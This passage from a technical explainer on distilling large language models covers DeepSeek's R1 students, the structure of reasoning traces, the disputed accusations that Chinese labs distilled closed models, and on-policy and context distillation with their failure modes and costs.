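| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
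| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Style cannot explain these scores, because the grader compares each contest answer with a known number. Several things had changed since 2023: R1's traces include long reasoning, the developers could check many of the answers automatically, and the base models were stronger. DeepSeek's results do not show how much each change contributed.

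Parts of the older finding still hold. The base model still matters a great deal. The Llama student with 70 billion parameters did slightly worse on AIME than the Qwen student with 32 billion, although both learned from the same data. Coverage matters too. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by almost 20 points on AIME but trailed it by 16 on both the science questions and the programming test. A model that small has limited room for scientific facts, and traces that show how to work through a problem do not supply many.

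### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The second-to-last row of the table comes from a direct comparison, in which DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning instead of R1's traces. The training used mathematics, code and science problems and ran for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model solved 47.0% of the AIME problems, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student, and scored lower on every other test too. In earlier trials with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME accuracy, and the models' answers grew longer and more repetitive.

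Small models can still improve through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B with about 10,000 steps of it, and the model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek chose this model because it predates OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data could not have included any reasoning model's traces.

The result also depends on how well the developers do the reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025) describes a later attempt on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. A simple version of the algorithm reached 30% on AIME 2024, and five changes to the method raised the score to 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek used. That is 3 points above DeepSeek's run but more than 22 points below the distilled student.

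These comparisons leave out the cost of training the teacher, R1, a far larger model that learned through reinforcement learning. Distillation looks cheap because someone has already paid that cost. As with logit transfer, distillation makes the most sense when the teacher would exist anyway. DeepSeek also says that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

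By 2026 there was better evidence that the gains were real, but newer models had overtaken the students. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a retest of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, mostly on contests held after its release in January 2025, whose problems it could not have memorised. The student solved 46.5% of AIME 2024, 37.9% of AIME 2025 and 43.1% of AIME 2026. The first figure is lower than DeepSeek's 55.5%, presumably because the test settings differed, but there is no sign of a collapse on new problems. Across eight contests the student averaged 33.7%, compared with 6.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. Versions of the newer Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 36.0% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 39.9% after reinforcement learning.

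### What in a trace teaches

A reasoning trace contains facts, calculations, a final answer, and a way of organising the work, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. Experiments that damage one of these at a time suggest that the organisation matters most, at least for a student already trained on the subject.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 long traces, which raised its AIME 2024 score by 40 points to 56.7%. They then repeated the training with altered traces. Traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, and deleting words typical of reasoning, such as "wait", also had little effect. Shuffling or removing steps lowered accuracy much more.

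Correctness may still matter, because a long trace with a wrong final answer may consist mostly of valid steps. A shuffled trace contains the same steps, but they no longer follow from one another. Most likely, the student could already carry out the individual steps and needed examples of how to connect them.

That would also explain why so few traces can be enough. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) trained a student on R1's full traces for 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, including the 14.6% that ended in a wrong answer. The student still outperformed models trained with reinforcement learning alone. It also used more words associated with reconsidering a step or trying another approach. Since deleting such words from the training data does little harm, they are probably a by-product of the behaviour and not its cause.

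In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on traces of a search algorithm solving problems such as finding a path through a maze. When they then paired each problem with a trace from a different one, performance stayed about the same, and on some unfamiliar problems it improved. Intermediate text can evidently help a model even when it does not describe a solution to the problem at hand. These models had no earlier training on language, and their traces followed a rigid format, so the result may not carry over to a pretrained model learning from R1. It is still a reason to be cautious about treating a student's trace as an account of how it got its answer.

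A well-organised trace also helps little if the student cannot follow it. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that students with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. They often learned more from short traces or from a smaller teacher's traces. Mixing long and short traces, or traces from larger and smaller teachers, worked better than using either kind alone. This resembles the capacity gap in logit transfer.

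DeepSeek's smallest student reached 28.9% on AIME after training on a very strong teacher's long traces. DeepSeek did not train a second copy on shorter traces, so we can't tell whether that copy would have done better. DeepSeek also used 800,000 samples, and a small student may need many more examples than a large one to learn the same pattern. A developer with a small student and a limited budget has good reason to try shorter traces first.

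### Learning from closed models

Because trace transfer needs only text, anyone who can use a commercial model can try to distil it, whether or not its owner agrees. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

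Many closed models do not show users their full reasoning, which is what made R1's traces so useful. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek worked around this by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which supplies a reward for reinforcement learning rather than traces to train on.

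Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It has not published the underlying records, and it has a stake in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips. Anthropic also argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. Fortune (2026) discussed the complaint alongside Anthropic's own $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case. TechInformed reported that none of the three developers had responded by the time it published.

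The American government made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In this joint advisory, the three US security agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies recommend that American companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

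Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 appeared in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models. Those models could have contributed to later versions of V3 and R1, but not to the original R1 that produced the students described above.

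Anthropic published new figures in the same week. 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary, gives over 23 million exchanges for Moonshot between May and July and over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing requests from users of its Kimi to Claude and giving them Claude's answers.

The replies have come mostly from the Chinese government. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment for that article. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and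 described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and says that American laboratories routinely distil their own models. It objects to the use of fake accounts and to competitors using its models without permission.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, said that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model in developing Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Outside researchers also objected that there was no public evidence for the charge (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

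Xia's timeline is a good argument that Moonshot didn't build K3 from Fable's outputs, since nobody pretrains a large model in two weeks. It is a weaker argument against a late round of fine-tuning on those outputs. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Whether text alone is enough

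A technical objection to all these accusations is that distillation without logits is too inefficient to matter. An outsider sees only the token the teacher produced at each position, so the student has to estimate the other probabilities from noisy samples. If the provider also hides the teacher's reasoning, the outsider misses the most useful text.

Students can make large gains in reasoning without the teacher's word probabilities, although these can make training more efficient, especially for small students. DeepSeek's students learned entirely from text, and the 32-billion-parameter one came within about 7 points of its teacher, R1, on AIME. Kim and Rush's larger student learned far more from the teacher's translations than from its word probabilities. Adding the probabilities to the translations lowered that student's score slightly, from 18.9 to 18.7, but raised the Thai–English student's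 from 12.8 to 13.7.

The alleged volumes are also large enough for this kind of training. If DeepSeek's 800,000 samples averaged 5,000 tokens, they came to about 4 billion tokens, the same order of magnitude as the "billions of tokens" in the advisory. Even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are about nine times the 17,000 traces that raised a Qwen model's AIME score by 40 points. This comparison is loose because an exchange may not contain exactly one complete trace. A coding task can take dozens of exchanges, and a request to grade an answer yields no trace.

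Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle. A closed model's reconstruction of its reasoning may not match the original. But if students learn mainly from how a trace connects its steps, a plausible and orderly reconstruction might teach them nearly as well. None of these experiments tested that directly.

But a few billion tokens cannot replace pretraining. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was trained on about 3,000 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's samples are estimated to contain, and the R1 students all started from capable base models that had been expensive to train. The evidence supports the claim that a company could improve its model substantially by collecting a rival's answers, but not the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of how the Chinese companies build their models. Testing that claim would require knowing what went into the training data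 and how well the same base model does without that data, and neither the companies nor their accusers have published this information.

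## Having the teacher score the student's own answers

Trace transfer trains the student only on the teacher's text, so the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation provides that practice by having the student write the responses and the teacher score their tokens.

### How errors compound

Researchers met this problem earlier in imitation learning, where a machine learns a task such as driving by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses a learner that takes $T$ steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert encounters. One mistake can put the learner in a situation it has never seen, and it may then do badly at every remaining step. It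 has $T$ chances to make that mistake, which can affect up to $T$ steps, so its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

Errors can grow this fast when each output builds on the last, so that one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With an error rate of one in 1,000, Ross and colleagues' formula for such cases predicts 4.7 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100 and 17.7 in a sequence of 200. If someone corrected the learner after every step, it would average only 0.1 mistakes in the shorter sequence and 0.2 in the longer one.

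Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. It adds those answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats the process. If the trained learner differs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The cost therefore grows in proportion to the length $T$ only when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If one wrong action ruins everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The bound also assumes that the learner achieves a low error rate in its own situations, which it might not.

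Later theory weakens the case against fixed demonstrations. The quadratic bound comes from training that only counts disagreements with the expert, but language models train on cross-entropy, also called logarithmic loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this loss avoids quadratic growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner can represent the expert exactly. In that case, asking the expert about situations the learner gets into brings no improvement without further assumptions.

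A small student usually can't represent a large teacher exactly, though. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in that case, next-token training can multiply the best possible student's error by a factor proportional to the answer's length. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) gives an example where this happens even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. But Rohatgi and colleagues' result covers every method that adds up a loss for each token, including those that consult an expert about situations the learner itself reaches. Theory therefore does not guarantee that on-policy distillation will beat trace transfer, and the case for it rests mainly on experiments.

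### From rollout to update

Thinking Machines built their version on ordinary reinforcement-learning code. Each round has four steps:

1. The student writes a rollout for each prompt, and the software records the log-probability that the student gave each token it chose.
2. The teacher processes the rollout in a single pass, without writing anything, and the software records the log-probability that the teacher would have given each of those tokens.
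3. The software subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's, token by token.
4. The update makes tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative difference less likely, in proportion to the size of the difference.

The slightly changed student then writes new rollouts. The difference acts as a reward for each token:

$$r_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

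As before, $q$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's. The prompt is $x$, the token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything the student wrote before it. The average of this reward over the tokens the student might choose equals minus the reverse KL divergence at that position, so raising the reward brings the student's distribution closer to the teacher's.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" and the student writes "Add first: 5 + 2 = 7, and 7 × 3 = 21." Three of its tokens might get these rewards, calculated from invented probabilities using natural logarithms.

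| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add" at the start | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| "7" after "5 + 2 =" | 0.70 | 0.98 | +0.34 |
| "21" after "7 × 3 =" | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

The wrong final answer gets a slightly positive reward because 7 × 3 is 21. The penalty falls on "Add", where the student went wrong. Reinforcement learning with a single reward for the whole answer would have treated all three tokens alike. Thinking Machines show a real example, in which a student does arithmetic about ice cubes in a frying pan and overlooks that they melt. The tokens that began its errors got large penalties, but its final answer did not.

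A penalty discourages one token without identifying a better one. Song and Zheng point out that a negative reward raises the logit of every other token in proportion to the probability the student already gives it. Suppose the student's alternatives to "Add" are "The", with a probability of 0.35, and "Multiply", with 0.05, while the teacher gives them 0.07 and 0.90. Penalising "Add" then raises the logit of "The" seven times as much as that of "Multiply". The student picks "Multiply" one time in 20 and then gets a reward of about 2.9. Averaged over many rollouts, the logit of "Multiply" rises the most, but a good token that the student almost never picks gets very little direct reinforcement.

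One way around this is to compare the two models' probabilities for several tokens at each position, not just the one the student chose. The extra comparisons seem to help little. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that scoring only the chosen token worked about as well as comparing probabilities for the student's 64 most likely tokens.

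The size of the reward may not matter much either. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, replaced each reward with +1 or −1, according to its sign. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student then averaged 65.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.1% for the full rewards. It still reached 64.5% when they rewarded only the fewer than 1.5% of tokens that the teacher rated much more likely than the student did. They argue that the student keeps returning to similar situations, so each update only has to move it in the right direction, and the reward changes sign if the student overshoots.

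### GKD and MiniLLM

Two papers brought this approach to language models in June 2023. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced generalised knowledge distillation, or GKD. Its two main settings are the share of training text that the student writes, from none to all, and the divergence, which can be forward KL, reverse KL or something in between. Any text the student doesn't write comes from a fixed dataset. The best divergence depended on the task, and moving towards reverse KL made the student's answers less varied.

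The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and the students had 77 million to 800 million. Training entirely on the students' own text improved them 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic. All the students had supervised fine-tuning first, because a teacher's scores are of little use on text that is mostly nonsense.

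*MiniLLM* (2023) uses reverse KL over complete answers to keep a small student from writing text that the teacher never would. Song and Zheng note that working with complete answers also accounts for how each token affects the ones after it. Thinking Machines leave this effect out, so a token's reward depends only on that token. They tried including the rewards of later tokens and saw no improvement.

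### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known figures, which Thinking Machines reproduces, come from Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models. Alibaba started with a student already trained on a teacher's traces, then continued its training in two ways.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Traces, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
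| Traces, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing time. As with DeepSeek's R1 students, the comparison leaves out the computing time used to train the teacher.

Thinking Machines then tried the method themselves on Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning on traces for 400,000 prompts brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, raised its score to 70%. They estimate that reaching 70% with more traces would have taken about 2 million prompts, with 9 times as much computation if the traces already existed and 30 times as much if the teacher still had to generate them.

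Those savings are less certain than Alibaba's. Thinking Machines did not train on 2 million prompts but extended the trend from smaller runs, and they did not run reinforcement learning for comparison. They also mention that their teacher was Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the student's own base model, because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model they had planned to use. (Their cost estimate still assumes the larger one.)

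### Merging specialists

On-policy distillation has become a standard way to combine specialist models. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek trained each expert behind DeepSeek-V4 with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in one domain. A single student then wrote its own responses in all the domains and trained with reverse KL against the experts. MiMo-V2-Flash gave the procedure its usual name, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. NVIDIA used more than ten specialist teachers, each with its own training process, for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

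Usually only one teacher scores each answer, so the mathematics expert scores answers to mathematics problems and the coding expert scores code. The student can then lose skill in one domain while it trains on another. Lin and colleagues propose having all the teachers score every answer. If every teacher rates a token more likely than the student does, or every teacher rates it less likely, the update moves the student toward the teachers. If the teachers disagree, the update follows the expert in that domain, unless another teacher's score points strongly the other way, in which case the token gets no reward. This method outperformed the usual one in mathematics and code, but with ten teachers it would take a lot of compute, since each would have to process every answer.

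### Teachers that do not suit the student

A teacher can be unsuitable for reasons other than its size. Li and colleagues gave the same student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. One was Alibaba's finished model, answering without extended reasoning, and the other was that model's base version after reinforcement learning alone. The second was the better teacher, and its likeliest next tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start of training. The overlap with the first teacher later caught up, but the student's accuracy did not. They conclude that teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning.

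Li and colleagues' main remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's traces first. After training on 200,000 traces, the student learned much more from the finished model and performed much better than one that went straight to on-policy distillation. But it also had far more training, so greater compatibility may not explain the whole gain. Using prompts from the teacher's training also helps, as does just copying the wording they put around each problem. Li and colleagues recommend mixing in other prompts, because training only on prompts from the teacher's training made the student's answers less varied.

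A teacher can also reason in a way compatible with the student's and still have nothing new to teach it. Li and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-1.5B and R1-Distill-7B, two small Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. The 7B model scores higher, but using it as the teacher did not improve the 1.5B model. They then used JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after further reinforcement learning, as the student. With R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher, it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell back just as far with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The two R1 models had learned from the same data and evidently gave almost the same guidance on the student's text. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a teacher that has learned something extra, for instance through reinforcement learning.

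### Training that stalls

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven student-teacher pairs, with each student trained for 200 updates on the reverse KL between student and teacher. The last column gives the share of the original accuracy gap between student and teacher that the student closed.

| Student | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Accuracy gain (points) | Gap closed |
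|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Itself after reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 7.7 | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (code) | Qwen3-14B | 40.5% | 0.8 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 65.1% | 22.8 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 2.1 | 14.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (mathematics) | Itself after reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 12.0 | 70.7% |
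| R1-Distill-1.5B (mathematics) | R1-Distill-7B after reinforcement learning | 37.7% | 6.3 | 20.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (mathematics) | R1-Distill-7B | 34.3% | 2.8 | 15.6% |

The table supports Li and colleagues' advice, since both of the larger mathematics teachers helped more after reinforcement learning. It also shows a separate problem, which is that with every larger teacher the loss stopped falling while much of it remained. By the end of training, it had fallen by an average of only 25.1%, compared with 96.2% when the teacher was a further-trained version of the student.

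In the runs where Zhao and colleagues measured the training signal, it faded early. With larger teachers, their estimate of its strength, based on the size of the gradient relative to the remaining loss, fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss was left. They also prove that a student can catch up with a teacher whose weights are close enough to its own, which may explain why further-trained versions of the student work so well as teachers. They do not claim to know why the signal fades with other teachers.

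The scores themselves do not seem to be the problem. Li and colleagues found that scores from R1-Distill-7B, the teacher that failed, separated R1-Distill-1.5B's correct answers from its incorrect ones about as well as scores from JustRL-1.5B, the teacher that succeeded. They guess, but have not tested, that the failing teacher's rewards pull the student's weights in conflicting directions and largely cancel out.

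Nobody has found a reliable fix. Zhao and colleagues tried comparing the full distributions and sampling eight rollouts per prompt instead of one, but neither made much difference. They also tried fine-tuning on the teacher's answers first, as Li and colleagues recommend. For two students, this gave final accuracies of 40.2% and 22.6%, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% without it. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Li and colleagues started from a base model, while these students had already learned to write worked solutions.

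Training can still help when the loss stalls. The largest gain in the table, 22.8 points, came from a larger teacher whose student closed less than half the gap. Still, the results help explain why merging specialists works well, since those teachers usually share the student's base model. But somebody has to train the specialists with reinforcement learning first. If a developer needs only one specialist, and it is already the right size, distilling it into another copy of its base model gains nothing.

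### Scores that fade in long answers

DAgger's guarantee depends on the expert being able to recover from the learner's mistakes. Li and colleagues tested this by cutting off long student answers at various points and letting the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because the teacher can change little in a nearly complete answer.

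Training also worked best with responses of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and became unstable late on when the limit was 10,000 or 15,000. In the longest runs, the student's choices first became more random at the end of its answers, and this randomness spread towards the beginning as training went on.

Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* that a 32-billion-parameter teacher's next-token predictions became less certain as the student's text grew longer. Its predictions stayed much more certain when it continued its own text, so length alone was not the cause. When predictions are uncertain, the teacher gives many tokens similar probabilities, so its scores hardly distinguish one choice from another.

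They argue that the student's existing preferences then reinforce themselves, but the opposite seems to happen, at least when the teacher is completely undecided. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of a third each and the student gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the student's most likely token gets a reward of −0.88 and the others get +1.20. Training therefore makes the student less decided too, which fits the growing randomness that Li and colleagues saw.

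Liu and colleagues' remedy is to add a reward at positions where the student is uncertain, favoring choices after which the teacher would be more confident about the following token. This raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average on six benchmarks by 2.57 points over ordinary on-policy distillation, and its AIME 2026 score by 4.92 points with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. However, a teacher can also be very confident about text that is wrong or makes no progress toward an answer.

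*Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (Xin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that once a student has made a bad error or begun to repeat itself, the teacher's predictions may start to match the student's. The divergence between them is then low, so the student gets hardly any correction. Xin and colleagues therefore stop the rollout when the divergence stays low over a long stretch. Across two students and four mathematics benchmarks, this shortened the average rollout by 60%, from 1,480 tokens to 596, and raised average accuracy slightly, from 30.27% to 31.08%. Stopping at random points or after a fixed 1,024 tokens did not work as well.

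### Rewards for length

A low reverse KL always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour, which is why Thinking Machines call it "unhackable". However, a teacher can also assign a high probability to text that it would never have written itself. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as its teacher. Afterwards, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own answers, 2.1% reached the limit and none were severely repetitive. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to only 5.4%, compared with 19.6% for the teacher.

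The loss had fallen smoothly throughout. Cui and colleagues found that even before training, the teacher gave the highest rewards to the student's long, repetitive answers, probably because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Training then made such answers more common, as reinforcement learning does when a reward is faulty. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and R1-Distill-1.5B as the student, correct and shorter answers got higher rewards, and accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. Even then, training mainly made correct answers more frequent on problems the student could already sometimes solve.

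Cui and colleagues' simplest remedy is to train the student only on answers that end before the length limit, which raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. Fine-tuning the student on good answers first also helped, because the student then produced fewer bad answers for the teacher to reward.

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* points out that a student can also improve its score by changing the length of its answers. The token rewards are negative on average whenever the two models differ. If training adds them up over a whole answer, the student can improve its total by stopping early, since 100 tokens at −0.1 each come to −10, but 20 come to only −2. If training averages them instead, the student can improve its score by padding. Adding 100 predictable tokens with a reward of zero to the 100-token answer raises its average from −0.1 to −0.05. The paper proposes capping extreme rewards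 or compressing them onto a logarithmic scale, which reduces these incentives without removing the teacher's guidance.

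## Turning help at answer time into trained ability

A developer can train a model to give, unaided, the answers it would have given with a long prompt, a worked solution or a vote over many attempts. This is called amortisation, because training the model once provides a gain that would otherwise require extra computation or context at every query.

Let $x$ be a prompt and $c$ the help. The teacher is the model with the help, and its distribution over answers is $q(\cdot \mid x, c)$. The student $p_\theta$ sees only $x$, and training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

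$$\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[D\big(q(\cdot \mid x, c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is a divergence such as forward KL. The help can be a text or a procedure. If it is a vote over 64 samples, $q$ is the distribution of the winning answer.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose a model samples 64 answers to every question and returns the most common one. If each answer takes one unit of compute, $N$ questions take $64N$ units. A student that answers each question once uses $N$ units, which saves 63 units per question.

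To train that student, the developer runs the vote on $M$ training questions, which takes as much compute as generating $64M$ answers, and then fine-tunes on the $M$ winning answers. Training on a text takes about three times as many operations as processing it, so fine-tuning adds about $3M$. Training reduces total compute when $63N$ exceeds $67M$, which happens when $N$ is more than about 6% larger than $M$.

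*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) uses 32 problems at each of 100 training steps, which gives a realistic $M$ of 3,200 training questions. Training then takes 214,400 units in total, and the break-even point is about 3,400 questions. A service that answers a million questions a day would reach it in about five minutes. With a vote over only 8 samples, the break-even point would be about 5,000 questions. It changes little because a larger vote adds computation both to training and to answering each question by vote.

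This calculation leaves out failed training runs and retraining when the base model changes. It also assumes that the student's single answer is as good as the vote, which is often untrue.

### Instructions

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a certain prompt were always present. In the original version, which dates from 2021, the teacher writes answers with the prompt in its context, and the student trains on them without it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answers instead. They minimise the reverse KL divergence at each position, with the prompt $c$ on the teacher's side only:

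$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Some of their prompts were instructions for answering medical questions or classifying harmful text. Others were lists of lessons that a model had written after attempting mathematics problems or simple puzzle games. Song and Zheng point out that the lessons helped in mathematics, but putting the raw attempts in the prompt lowered accuracy.

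The table gives accuracy in percent. For the lessons, Ye and colleagues first picked the best-scoring list from a pool of 300.

| Task and model | Unaided | With the prompt | Original method, no prompt | On-policy method, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban puzzles, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Frozen Lake game, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
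| Medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Harmful text, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Both methods clearly work. The on-policy method came out ahead in most of the comparisons, but the evidence that it is better is weaker than it looks, because each game test had only 128 games and its lead in Sokoban was just three games.

Distilling a prompt takes more queries to recover the training compute than distilling votes does. Ye and colleagues trained on 50 batches of 128 answers, or 6,400 in all. Suppose the list of lessons and each answer both reach the limit they set for mathematics, 16,384 tokens. For each training answer, the student writes 16,384 tokens, the teacher reads twice that many, and the update takes about as much compute as processing three times that many. Each later query avoids processing the 16,384-token list, so training breaks even after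 about 38,400 queries. A provider can also process a shared prompt once and reuse the stored result, which would make the break-even point much higher.

### Worked solutions, hints and feedback

Privileged information, such as the correct answer, is available only during training, so training is the only way to benefit from it, and there is no computation to save at answer time.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show the teacher a question with an expert's response and ask it to answer in its own way. The student answers the same question without seeing the expert's response, and training brings its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Their derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked better in practice. The teacher's weights follow the student's with a lag.

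On a tool-use test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right call in 42% of cases unaided and in 100% with the example in its prompt. The example contains the right call, so the model may have copied it. However, Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found all of them valid, which suggests that the teacher wasn't only copying. The students trained this way learned new tasks better and forgot less than students fine-tuned directly on the examples. A model that makes poor use of an example in its prompt is also a poor teacher, and Song and Zheng note that the smallest model in the study did worse with this method than with ordinary fine-tuning.

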